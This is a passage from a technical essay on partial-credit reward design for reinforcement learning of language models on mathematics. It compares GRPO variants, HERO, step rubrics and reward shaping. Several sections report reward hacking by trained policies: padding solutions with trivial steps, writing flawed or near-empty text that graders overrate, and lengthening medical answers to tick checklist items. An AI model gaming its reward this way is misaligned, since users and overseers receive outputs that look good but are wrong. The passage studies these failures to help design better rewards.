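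The grader therefore needs to be tested repeatedly on the policy's own proofs. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of those answers correctly, but 59% of pairs of the policy's own. One trained only on the policy's answers scored 63% on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. Reward models that did well only on other models' answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

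Having experts check a grader throughout training is expensive, so researchers mostly rely on a second model. In an early run by Qu and colleagues, the reward from the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, rose together with the marks that Gemini 3 Pro gave on two separate sets of problems. This is reassuring, although both graders could overrate the same things. Qu and colleagues' human evaluator found that Gemini was sometimes slightly too generous.

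We can check a grader on problems with known final answers, without relying on another model's judgment. The grader reads each complete solution without the answer key, and we then use the key to count how many of the solutions it accepted were wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved graders' results on proof benchmarks but not their precision on final-answer problems. They conclude that current models often give credit for style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

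## How should the marks enter the training update?

Even accurate marks can train a policy badly, depending on how the training program converts them into advantages. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, and the grader gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The mean is 0.105 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so GRPO gives the last rollout an advantage of 0.015 / 0.0087, or +1.73, and the others −0.58. If the reward is binary and one of the four rollouts is right, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.433, and the right rollout's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, also +1.73. The gap of 0.02, which might vanish if the grader marked the same solutions again, therefore moves the policy as much as the only correct solution in a group.

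### Dividing by the standard deviation

The simplest remedy, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. The rollout with 0.12 then has an advantage of +0.015, one-fiftieth of the +0.75 for the lone correct rollout. Larger differences are mostly preserved. In the group with two copies of solution B and two of D, marks of 5/7 and 0 give advantages of ±0.36, compared with ±0.5 for two right and two wrong answers under a binary reward.

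For binary rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation σ makes little difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a binary group is proportional to σ, and that it would be proportional to σ² without the division. In a group of eight solutions with both right and wrong answers, σ lies between 0.33 (one right or one wrong) and 0.5 (four of each), so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

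With fractional rewards, σ can be almost arbitrarily small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this for recommender models, where the reward for an item was the share of responders who had named it. An item named by one responder in 40 could earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. One model's training diverged after about 850 steps. A different model, with a control on length, trained normally on the same kind of reward and benefited from dividing by σ, so the paper treats the amplification of small reward differences as a worst case.

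Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, argue that the division hurts when most of the spread in a group is noise. When they trained a chat model on a reward model's scores, omitting the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. Omitting it made little difference with binary rewards on mathematics. Neither experiment used graded marks for mathematical solutions, but the argument about noise should apply to such marks too.

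Omitting the division doesn't make the marks more accurate. Within a group, the same rollouts still go up or down, in the same proportions. Groups with little spread count for less, including those where the small differences were real. A program can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall scale steady without magnifying any one group. It can also discard groups whose marks are nearly equal, as MiniMax does for proofs, but the cutoff matters. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) drops groups with a standard deviation below 0.0001, which would keep the group with marks of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. It also clips advantages at ±3, but no advantage in its groups of eight can exceed √7 (about 2.65), so the clip never takes effect.

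### Adding the marks to the answer's reward

Most designers who grade the working also want to keep the verdict on the answer. The obvious way is a weighted sum:

r = w · y + (1 − w) · q

Here y is the binary reward for the answer, q is the mark for the working, rescaled from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the answer. For the AIME problem, q can come from the factoring scheme without its last mark, which was for the answer. That leaves 6 marks, of which A earns all 6, B earns 5, and C and D earn none.

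A wrong solution outranks a right one whenever its lead in q, multiplied by 1 − w, is greater than w. For example, B (wrong, q = 0.83) outranks C (right, q = 0) if w is below about 0.45. If w is at least 0.5, no wrong solution can outrank a right one, provided that q stays between 0 and 1.

Some designers would be happy to see B rank above C, but the sum doesn't account for why a wrong solution got a high mark. A proof-like text that fooled the grader gets the same q as B's sound algebra, and when w is low, it also beats a correct solution with terse working.

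In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested weighted sums of a verifier's verdict and the score from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verdict, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone. The weight of 0.9 did worst, though it should have been the safest, and the scale of the scores may explain why. AceMath's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 (the researchers tried cutoffs for correctness as high as 7). If they entered the sum unscaled, then with a weight of 0.9, a wrong solution that scored 10 points higher than a correct one would gain 1 from the score and lose only 0.9 from the verdict.

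### Counting the marks only when the answer is right

A gate removes that risk by multiplying the mark by y, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for its working. *StructReward* uses one to train models on problems with images. Its reward is

R = 0.10 f + 0.25 y + 0.75 y q (1 + 0.15 c)

where f is 1 if the solution has the required format, and c is 1 if the result of the last step matches the stated answer. A well-formatted wrong solution earns 0.10, and a right one between 0.35 and 1.21.

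Each step must end with a boxed result, and a program, rather than a model, compares these results in order with the correct steps of one stored solution to the same problem. The mark q is the share of the policy's steps that match. This takes little compute, but it penalises a valid derivation that passes through different intermediate results, as Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge. Another flaw is that leaving steps out can raise q, although padding a solution with irrelevant steps lowers it. A one-step solution containing only the right answer matches on 1 step out of 1 if the stored solution also ends with that answer, so it receives the full 1.21.

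The gate has a serious drawback on hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, the gate multiplies every q by 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update, just as under the binary reward. Gating can separate sound solutions from lucky ones, but it doesn't help with all-wrong groups, which were much of the reason to use partial credit.

*StructReward*'s results don't show whether the gate is a good idea. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points for models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the baselines were the same models before any of the paper's training, which also included imitation of worked solutions and exercises in spotting errors. There was no run without the gate, or with a binary reward instead of the graded one.

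### Ranking within right and wrong answers

Tao and colleagues wanted a signal from all-wrong groups without letting a wrong answer overtake a right one. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), splits each group by the verifier's verdict and rescales the reward model's score s separately in each part, which they call stratified normalization:

- for wrong answers, r = −α + 2α · (s − min) / (max − min)
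- for right answers, r = (1 − β) + 2β · (s − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are calculated separately for each part, and the program adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With α = β = 0.05, wrong answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model determines the order within each part but can't raise a wrong answer above a right one.

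The table applies all of this to the four solutions, using q in place of both AceMath's score and the share of matching steps. All four solutions are assumed to have a valid format and a consistent final answer. Each cell gives the reward, then GRPO's advantage in brackets.

| Solution | Sum, w = 0.7 | Sum, w = 0.3 | Gated | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, q = 1) | 1.00 (+1.32) | 1.00 (+1.44) | 1.21 (+1.69) | 1.05 (+1.09) |
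| B (wrong, q = 0.83) | 0.25 (−0.61) | 0.58 (+0.31) | 0.10 (−0.75) | 0.05 (−0.90) |
| C (right, q = 0) | 0.70 (+0.55) | 0.30 (−0.46) | 0.35 (−0.20) | 0.95 (+0.90) |
| D (wrong, q = 0) | 0.00 (−1.26) | 0.00 (−1.28) | 0.10 (−0.75) | −0.05 (−1.09) |
| Each B in the group B, B, D, D | 0.25 (+1) | 0.58 (+1) | 0.10 (0) | 0.05 (+1) |

The gate keeps C's reward above those of both wrong solutions, but C's advantage is still negative because A's high reward pulls the group's mean above C's reward. So a rule that never ranks a wrong answer above a right one can still make a right answer less likely. Under HERO, the update for the mixed group is close to the binary one, and the marks matter mainly when the answers are all wrong or all right.

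That last row also shows that HERO brings back the problem of small differences, because its rescaling stretches any gap between the best and worst wrong answers to the full 2α. The marks 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 become −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, and if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the last rollout again gets +1.73. The small α limits the effect only if the program omits the division. HERO partly guards against this by giving each problem a weight that rises with the spread of the reward model's scores, but the weight never falls much below a half. As written, the weight multiplies every reward in the group, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It can work only if the program skips that division or applies the weight afterwards.

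The experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base after brief imitation training, with 2,000 training problems. Each cell gives average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers a program can check, then on two where GPT-4o compared the answers:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
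| Mixed | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every row. (The reward model's results for hard and mixed problems are identical on each of the four checkable benchmarks, so one set is probably a copying error.) With a weaker starting model, HERO led the better of the other two methods by 2.0 points on the checkable benchmarks after training on easy problems. When the reward model was used alone, the average score it gave on hard-to-verify problems rose above 40, while accuracy on MATH problems fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150.

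In one ablation, ranking only the wrong answers and giving right ones a flat reward scored 61.4% on the checkable benchmarks and 68.4% on the harder-to-check problems. What appears to be the opposite arrangement scored 59.4% and 62.2%. This suggests that a gate, which grades only the right answers, keeps the less useful half of the information.

It is less clear why ranking the wrong answers helped. Tao and colleagues defend AceMath's reliability by showing that, in the median group, it scored the right solution above the wrong one in 92% of pairs. But HERO never uses the score for that comparison, since the verifier has already made it. HERO needs the score to order wrong solutions correctly, which the 92% figure doesn't measure. Part of the gain may come from right answers that the verifier rejected. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answers, the best rule-based verifier missed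 about a third of the correct ones. Ranking these above the answers that are actually wrong would help the policy without giving partial credit in the usual sense.

### Attaching the marks to steps

Sums, gates and HERO all give each rollout a single number. Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), the method of Xie and colleagues, instead gives each step its own marks and adds them to the advantage from the answer. GPT-5 wrote the marking schemes for about 16,000 problems by comparing its own correct and flawed solutions. Each scheme has at most eight items, including one for the final answer. The others cover expected steps, known mistakes, and bonuses for good optional ideas.

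During training the policy numbers its steps, and a judge decides for each item whether the solution satisfies it and which step it belongs to. The marks are

- +0.8 / (number of expected steps in the scheme) for each expected step the solution contains,
- −1.0 / (number of listed mistakes) for each mistake it makes,
- +1.0 / (number of bonuses) for each bonus it earns.

The program adds up the marks for step k of rollout i to get d(k, i). It then normalises them across the rollouts that have at least one item at step k, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

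A(k, i) = (r_i − mean r) / (standard deviation of r) + (d(k, i) − mean d_k) / (standard deviation of d_k)

Here r is 0.9 for a right answer plus 0.1 for a valid format. If only one rollout has an item at step k, the second term is 0.

A marking scheme for the AIME problem might list three expected steps (complete the square, factor, list every case) and one mistake (keeping only the pairs with the larger factor first). A and B both complete the square in step 1 and factor in step 2. In step 3, A lists every case and earns 0.27, while B makes the listed mistake and loses 1. These marks normalise to +1 and −1. Adding the advantages from the answers brings the totals for step 3 to +2 for A and −2 for B.

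The result for B's good algebra depends on how the judge handles the algebra missing from C and D. If it reports that the missing items have no relevant step, only A and B are compared at steps 1 and 2. They earn the same marks there, so the second term is 0 and B's algebra receives the full penalty of −1 for its wrong answer. If the judge instead assigns the missing items to the first steps of C and D, A and B score above them, and the second term of +1 cancels B's penalty. Human annotators and the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on the step for about 81% of items. The method also compares steps by number, so at step 2 it may compare factoring in one solution with completing the square in another.

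The main comparison is with Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which combines a scheme's items into one score for the whole solution. SRaR's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B (72.53% against 68.96%) and by 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B (75.81% against 73.06%). For Qwen3-32B, about 85% of the gain came from Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the researchers sampled only one answer per problem. Its gains on the two AIME sets, where they averaged over 32 answers, were below one point. The gains for Qwen3-8B were more even across benchmarks, and on OlympiadBench they rose from 0.7 points on the easiest fifth of problems to 13.4 on the hardest. With two other judges, SRaR's lead shrank to about 2 points.

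Keeping the two terms separate stops marks from the scheme from affecting the mean and standard deviation for the answers. Xie and colleagues argue that it also means no rollout can raise its overall advantage by gaming the scheme. This is too strong, because the second term still goes into the sum, and a step that wrongly satisfies an item still benefits. Merging the terms lowered average accuracy by only half a point, to 72.06%. When the marks were not normalised at each step, accuracy fell to 56.76%, and the policy ended up writing each solution as a single step.

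The most striking difference was in looping, where a model keeps restarting or correcting its work without finishing. In 960 attempts at the 2025 AIME, 48.1% of RaR's solutions looped, compared with 26.5% of SRaR's. The researchers attribute RaR's looping to its reward, which credits visible effort such as rechecking. But the model had looped in 56.8% of its solutions before any of this training, so RaR changed the form of the looping rather than creating it. Self-correction phrases rose from an average of 0.9 per solution before training to 25.4 after RaR and 14.8 after SRaR.

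Looping may account for nearly all of SRaR's lead on this test. Among solutions that didn't loop, RaR's model was right 53.4% of the time and SRaR's 52.8%. Among those that looped, RaR's was right 24.2% of the time and SRaR's 42.5%. So SRaR's policy seems to have been better mainly at finishing solutions, which is useful but isn't quite the same as being better at mathematics. This comparison is rough, because the two groups of non-looping solutions may cover different problems.

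### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based reward shaping, which Conditional Reward Modeling uses for its step scores, adds rewards without changing which policy is best. The idea arose from failures like one in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, where a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

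Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. For a mathematical solution, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and with no discounting of later rewards the extra reward for going from s_t to s_{t+1} is

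F_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over a solution of N steps these add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

because the intermediate potentials cancel. The bicycle would gain nothing from a circle, since it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same for every solution to a given problem, so it can't affect which one is best, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one worth 100 with a potential of 10 and one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, adding the potentials makes the worthless state look better, by 1,000 to 110. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends fixes this, because every solution's total reward then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), and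 the order of policies stays the same. This holds however inaccurate the potential is, so a bad grader could slow learning but couldn't change which policy is best.

Under this condition, partial credit cancels out of a solution's total reward. Let Φ be the fraction of the 7 marks earned so far on the AIME problem. Solution B gains 2/7 for completing the square, 2/7 for factoring and 1/7 for half the list, then loses 5/7 when it stops, because the potential must end at 0. Its total is 0, the same as D's. A gains 7/7, loses it again, and keeps only the reward for its right answer. The marks can still give the policy earlier feedback that it is on a good path, if the training method credits steps separately. But they would have no effect in a method that uses one score per rollout, as ordinary GRPO does.

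A graded outcome reward therefore can't meet the condition and still score B above D, as it is meant to. Weighted sums, gates, HERO and marking schemes all let a solution keep its marks. These marks are what *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) calls one-time milestone bonuses, which a policy can't collect repeatedly but which can still change which solutions it favors. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims the guarantee for a bonus based on the quality of reasoning. In its derivation, however, the bonuses add up to the bonus for the finished solution, which is the final potential that Grześ requires to be 0.

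Step rewards can come closer, but GRPO's normalisation interferes. Subtracting an average reward from every step makes a solution's total depend on its number of steps, a length bias that Cheng and colleagues encountered with PURE. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards a tool use by how much it changes the model's success. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the paper claims no overall guarantee, partly because of GRPO's normalisation. Kim and Yun are similarly careful about their rewards for Lean tactics. The ideal potential would be the true chance of completing the proof, but that chance is unknown, so they use it only as a guide to what good step rewards should look like.

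A scheme that fails the condition won't necessarily do harm. Ng and colleagues proved that any other form of extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the task, but in mathematics we often do. If only complete, correct solutions get 7 out of 7, a policy that can always produce one has nothing to gain from doing anything else. Binary and graded rewards can conflict when the policy can't always do so. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another reliably produces a solution like B, worth 5/7. The binary reward favours the first approach, by 0.60 to 0, but the graded reward favours the second, by 0.71 to 0.60, and so trains the policy to use an approach that never solves the problem.

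HERO limits this loss of accuracy without eliminating it. Its reward never differs from the binary reward by more than 0.05, so the policy that maximises it can be at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. This bound no longer holds once GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

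## When does partial credit make training worse?

Partial credit can make training worse in three ways. The policy can stop improving once it reliably earns partial credit, it can learn to meet an easy requirement at the expense of a hard one, or it can learn to write what the grader rewards instead of solving the problem. These problems have different causes and need different remedies, although people often call all three reward hacking.

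### Stopping at part marks

In the earlier example, a cautious approach always earns 0.7, while a full attempt solves the problem 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Under the graded reward, the cautious approach earns more on average, even though it never solves the problem. In theory, training leads the policy to choose the cautious approach. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that, with exact gradients, a policy choosing among fixed options ends up on the one with the highest expected reward.

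The result depends on how the scheme marks failed full attempts. If they earn 0.3 on average, a full attempt is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the reward favours it. The trap therefore requires a scheme that gives high marks to modest solutions and little credit to failed full attempts. The policy could also escape by getting better at full attempts, since they are worth more than 0.7 once they succeed over 70% of the time. But it has to make full attempts to improve at them, and training keeps making them rarer.

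GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps here, although it causes problems elsewhere. In a group of seven cautious solutions and one full attempt, the full attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails, even though its reward is only 0.3 higher than the others' if it succeeds and 0.7 lower if it fails. At a success rate of 60%, its average advantage is +0.53, so full attempts become more likely again whenever they get rare. GRPO would therefore keep a mixture of both approaches at this success rate, but it would drop full attempts if the rate were below 50%. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would drop them even at 60%.

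In *ULTRALOGIC*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct report of partial credit trapping models at imperfect answers. They trained models on automatically generated logic puzzles and used a program to score each answer from 0 to 1, for example by the share of entries that were right. In preliminary runs, models often stopped improving at partly correct answers. They suspected that any positive reward for a flawed answer weakens the incentive to find a perfect one. They therefore kept the reward of 1 for a perfect answer but replaced every other score S with S − 1, so an answer that is 90% right earns −0.1.

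They compared the rewards by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 easy puzzles. The tests included three mathematics competitions, the third being the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 75.2% | 66.1% | 47.1% |
| Binary | 81.7% | 69.1% | 52.3% |
| Graded, 0 to 1 | 76.9% | 66.3% | 53.0% |
| Graded, with S − 1 for imperfect answers | 82.6% | 71.3% | 56.6% |

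Training with ordinary graded marks produced less than half of the binary reward's gain on both AIME sets, but did slightly better than the binary reward on HMMT. The version with negative marks did best on all three.

Adding the same constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the minus sign can't explain the improvement. Adding 1 to the new rewards and halving them gives S/2 for an imperfect answer and 1 for a perfect one. The fix is therefore equivalent to halving the partial credit for every imperfect answer. This lowers the cautious approach's reward from 0.7 to 0.35, so a full attempt is worth more if it succeeds more than 35% of the time.

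Suppose a group has scores of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under ordinary graded marks, the advantages are +0.78, +0.47, +0.47 and −1.72, so the update reinforces the two near misses. Under the new marks, the advantages are +1.55, −0.16, −0.16 and −1.24, so the update slightly discourages the near misses. But if no answer in the group is perfect, the new marks change nothing. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with such a group, whose scores all lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

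This evidence has limited relevance to marking mathematical work, because the training tasks were logic puzzles and the scores measured how close the final answer was to the correct one rather than how much of the reasoning was sound.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave marks for the reasoning itself, but on a single competition problem. The task, from the 2025 AIME, is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors as (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A language model with 32 billion parameters judged which of five milestones each solution had reached:

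| Milestone | Marks |
|---|---|
| Starts a valid algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds how x and y are related | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs for at least one factor | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the overlap at (0, 0) | 0.25 |

The right answer earned 1, and 118, a near miss, earned 0.6. Any other answer earned the sum of the marks for its milestones. Later milestones earned more because Clay and colleagues feared that equal marks would encourage the policy to stop early. At 0.15 each, the first three milestones would have earned 0.45, but on the rising scale they earned 0.20. The program deducted 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the right answer and 0.5 for not putting the final answer in a box.

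Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a binary reward and 92.2% after training with the milestone marks. This strongly favors partial credit, but it doesn't show that the steeper scale was necessary, because Clay and colleagues report no run with equal marks. The model was also tested on the problem it trained on, so it may partly have learned to write 117, although they found that it combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike their reference solution.

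A second version of the model did stop at partial credit. Clay and colleagues had first trained it to avoid the correct solution, and it never reached 117 under either reward. With the milestone marks, its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the mark for answering 118. They see this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. That may be true, but the reward curve alone would have suggested that the model was getting the problem more than half right, when it never solved it.

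The same researchers also trained models to reproduce a film quote word for word, with a graded reward for similar spelling. Qwen3-1.7B initially produced the exact quote about 0.5% of the time, and reached 10% with the binary reward and 49% with the graded one. The graded reward did worse than the binary one, however, for a version that already produced the quote 14% of the time, which reached 98.7% with the binary reward. Clay and colleagues think this is because a close copy received too much reward.

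Another remedy is to design part marks that can't outweigh a full solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) awards marks for reaching points along a reference solution. A solution that reaches a later point by another route also gets full credit for the earlier ones, so no incomplete solution can outscore a complete one. The paper proves that this reward and the binary reward have the same best policies, provided that some policy reaches the answer almost every time. That assumption fails in the cautious approach example, where the best full attempt available succeeds only 60% of the time.

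### The easy requirement crowds out the hard one

A policy can get stuck on partial solutions even when full solutions have the highest expected reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy that chooses among a few complete answers to one problem. In their model, training changes the raw score of each answer y, from which the policy computes its probability, at the rate

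π(y) · A(y)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and A(y) is its reward minus the average reward. A common answer with a moderate advantage can therefore rise faster than a rare one with a larger advantage. One of their test cases has a full answer, a partial answer and three bad ones, with an average reward of 0:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Rate of change of raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
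| Full | 5% | 1 | +0.05 |
| Partial | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, an answer becomes more likely only if its raw score rises faster than the probability-weighted average. Here that average is +0.135, so the full answer becomes less likely at first even though it has the highest reward. As it becomes less likely, its score rises even more slowly, and the policy concentrates on the partial answer. If the partial answer earned −1, as the bad answers do, the full answer's score would rise at a rate of +0.095 while the average would be about −0.03, so the full answer would become more likely from the start.

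The policy still learns to give the full answer if training continues long enough. But Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay this for arbitrarily long when the full answer is rare enough at the start. A real training run would end long before the policy recovered.

The delay also depends on how much the partial and full answers have in common. The proof treats them as unrelated, but if they share features, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and the partial answer doesn't necessarily delay training. Solution B to the AIME problem has the same algebra as solution A, so credit for B should help the policy learn A. Credit for C, which gets its values by trial and error, would help much less. If reinforcing the partial answer moves the parameters in the opposite direction from reinforcing the full one, the policy may never reach the full answer.

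Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on instruction following, not mathematics. They added two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

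For example, suppose that in a group of eight responses, one meets both requirements, four meet only the easy one and three meet neither. With half marks, the advantage is +1.89 for the full success and +0.38 for each partial success, so the four partial successes together get almost as much reinforcement as the full success. With the binary reward, the full success has an advantage of +2.65 and all the others −0.38, so the update discourages meeting only the easy requirement.

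Once the policy always meets the easy requirement, half marks should in principle work as well as the binary reward, because every response then earns 0.5 or 1 and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would for 0 and 1. The policy stops improving only if it has by then become so unlikely to meet the hard requirement that every response in the group earns 0.5.

Half marks can also succeed where the binary reward fails. With some other pairs of very unequal requirements, the model quickly learned both from half marks. With the binary reward, it learned both for some of these pairs but not others, often because it almost never met both requirements at the start. Even in the main example favouring the binary reward, only about half of the binary runs succeeded, and in the rest the model learned neither requirement.

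The best predictor of whether half marks help or hurt training is how often the untrained policy already meets both requirements at once. If this happens often enough to appear in training, but much less often than partial success, the binary reward is usually the better choice. If it almost never happens, the binary reward has nothing to reinforce, and half marks may be the only way to start. This is a rule of thumb, since half marks sometimes worked even when the requirements were very unequal.

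Whether full successes appear often enough for training depends on the number of rollouts per prompt. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 responses per prompt from this model. If 1% of responses meet both requirements, a group of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one full success, but a group of eight has only an 8% chance. Half marks would therefore look better in the smaller groups that are common in mathematical training.

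Giving the hard requirement a larger weight may not be enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that models often concentrate on the easier of two rewards regardless of the weights. In their mathematics experiments, the rewards were for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. Giving the easier reward only when a solution also met the harder requirement worked better than raising the harder reward's weight. In the half-marks example, this rule would give 0 for meeting only the easy requirement, 0.5 for meeting only the hard one, and 1 for meeting both. It keeps partial credit for the hard requirement, but still gives no signal in groups where no response meets that requirement.

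### Writing for the grader

The third problem is that the grader can give high marks to text that deserves low ones. In an early example, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a step grader's scores to the reward for a right answer. The model they trained, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, learned to write long strings of trivial steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and later single words and an emoji. The first five steps earned 4.78 in total, almost as much as a right answer, which had a weight of 5 in their training runs.

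Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so steps that score below η are penalized and the rest get nothing. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that it leaves the second-to-last score unchanged and sets the last to 0, because the reward for the answer already covers the last step. The adjusted scores from any earlier step to the end then add up to that step's original score, because the later scores cancel.

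For solution B, with invented scores and η = 0.7, the two remedies together work as follows:

| Step | Score | After Clip | After Clip and Delta | Sum from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed square | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factored equation | 0.9 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Short list of pairs | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Answer of 28 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the short list is penalised for its step score, and extra steps can't raise the total. Clip alone would also prevent padding, but the sum from the first step onward would be −0.9, so the good algebra would also be penalised for the later mistakes.

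On MATH problems, the policy's accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training that rewarded only right answers. Adding the raw step scores lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and it fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse and brought accuracy to 31.4%, but that was only 0.8 points higher than without the step scores.

Both remedies, like the minimum rule for step scores, limit what a policy can gain by adding steps, but none of the three makes the grading of a single step more reliable. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy stopped exploiting its grader with trivial responses and instead put its whole solution into one long step.

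In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME competition problems using only a step grader's scores. The rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attributed 43% of the rise in reward to style. The result shows that when a policy can't solve the problems, the easiest way to raise its reward may be to write wrong solutions that the grader still scores highly. It doesn't show that the training destroyed an existing ability, because few models of that size can solve AIME problems.

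Tests on fixed solutions had already exposed weaknesses in the graders. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions or made them wordier, the scores of both graders they tested usually changed by less than 0.1, as they should. But one grader still gave high scores to solutions paired with the wrong question, and neither reliably penalised false assumptions inserted into the reasoning. The policies trained on these graders learned to exploit both. One grader rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other rewarded very short text with almost no content to get wrong. The grader that rewarded short text used the minimum step score, and it was exploited during training even though it had resisted another attack, in which the researchers searched for a string of tokens that would raise its score.

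### When scores rise and answers get worse

Marking schemes for whole responses can fail even if the judge applies each item correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this mainly for medical advice. After training with a weighted sum of checklist items as its reward, Qwen3-4B scored 32.1 on a medical benchmark with the same kind of items, up from 26.6. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response suited the patient's situation fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers had become four times as long, and the important advice was often hard to find in them.

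This happened mostly because the reward adds up the scores for separate items, so an easy item, such as a reminder to drink water, can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care. Before any training, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Making the answers 42% shorter barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria.

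The remedy was to put the items into a few groups and award a group's marks only if the response satisfies every item in it. Suppose a group has three equally weighted items, which the policy satisfies independently with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%. If the marks are summed, raising any of these probabilities by ten percentage points increases the expected reward by the same amount. If all three items must be satisfied, the same change to the hard item increases it nine times as much as a change to an easy one. The caps in the olympiad marking scheme have a similar, milder effect, since a proof that stops after the pigeonhole argument can't earn more than 3 marks.

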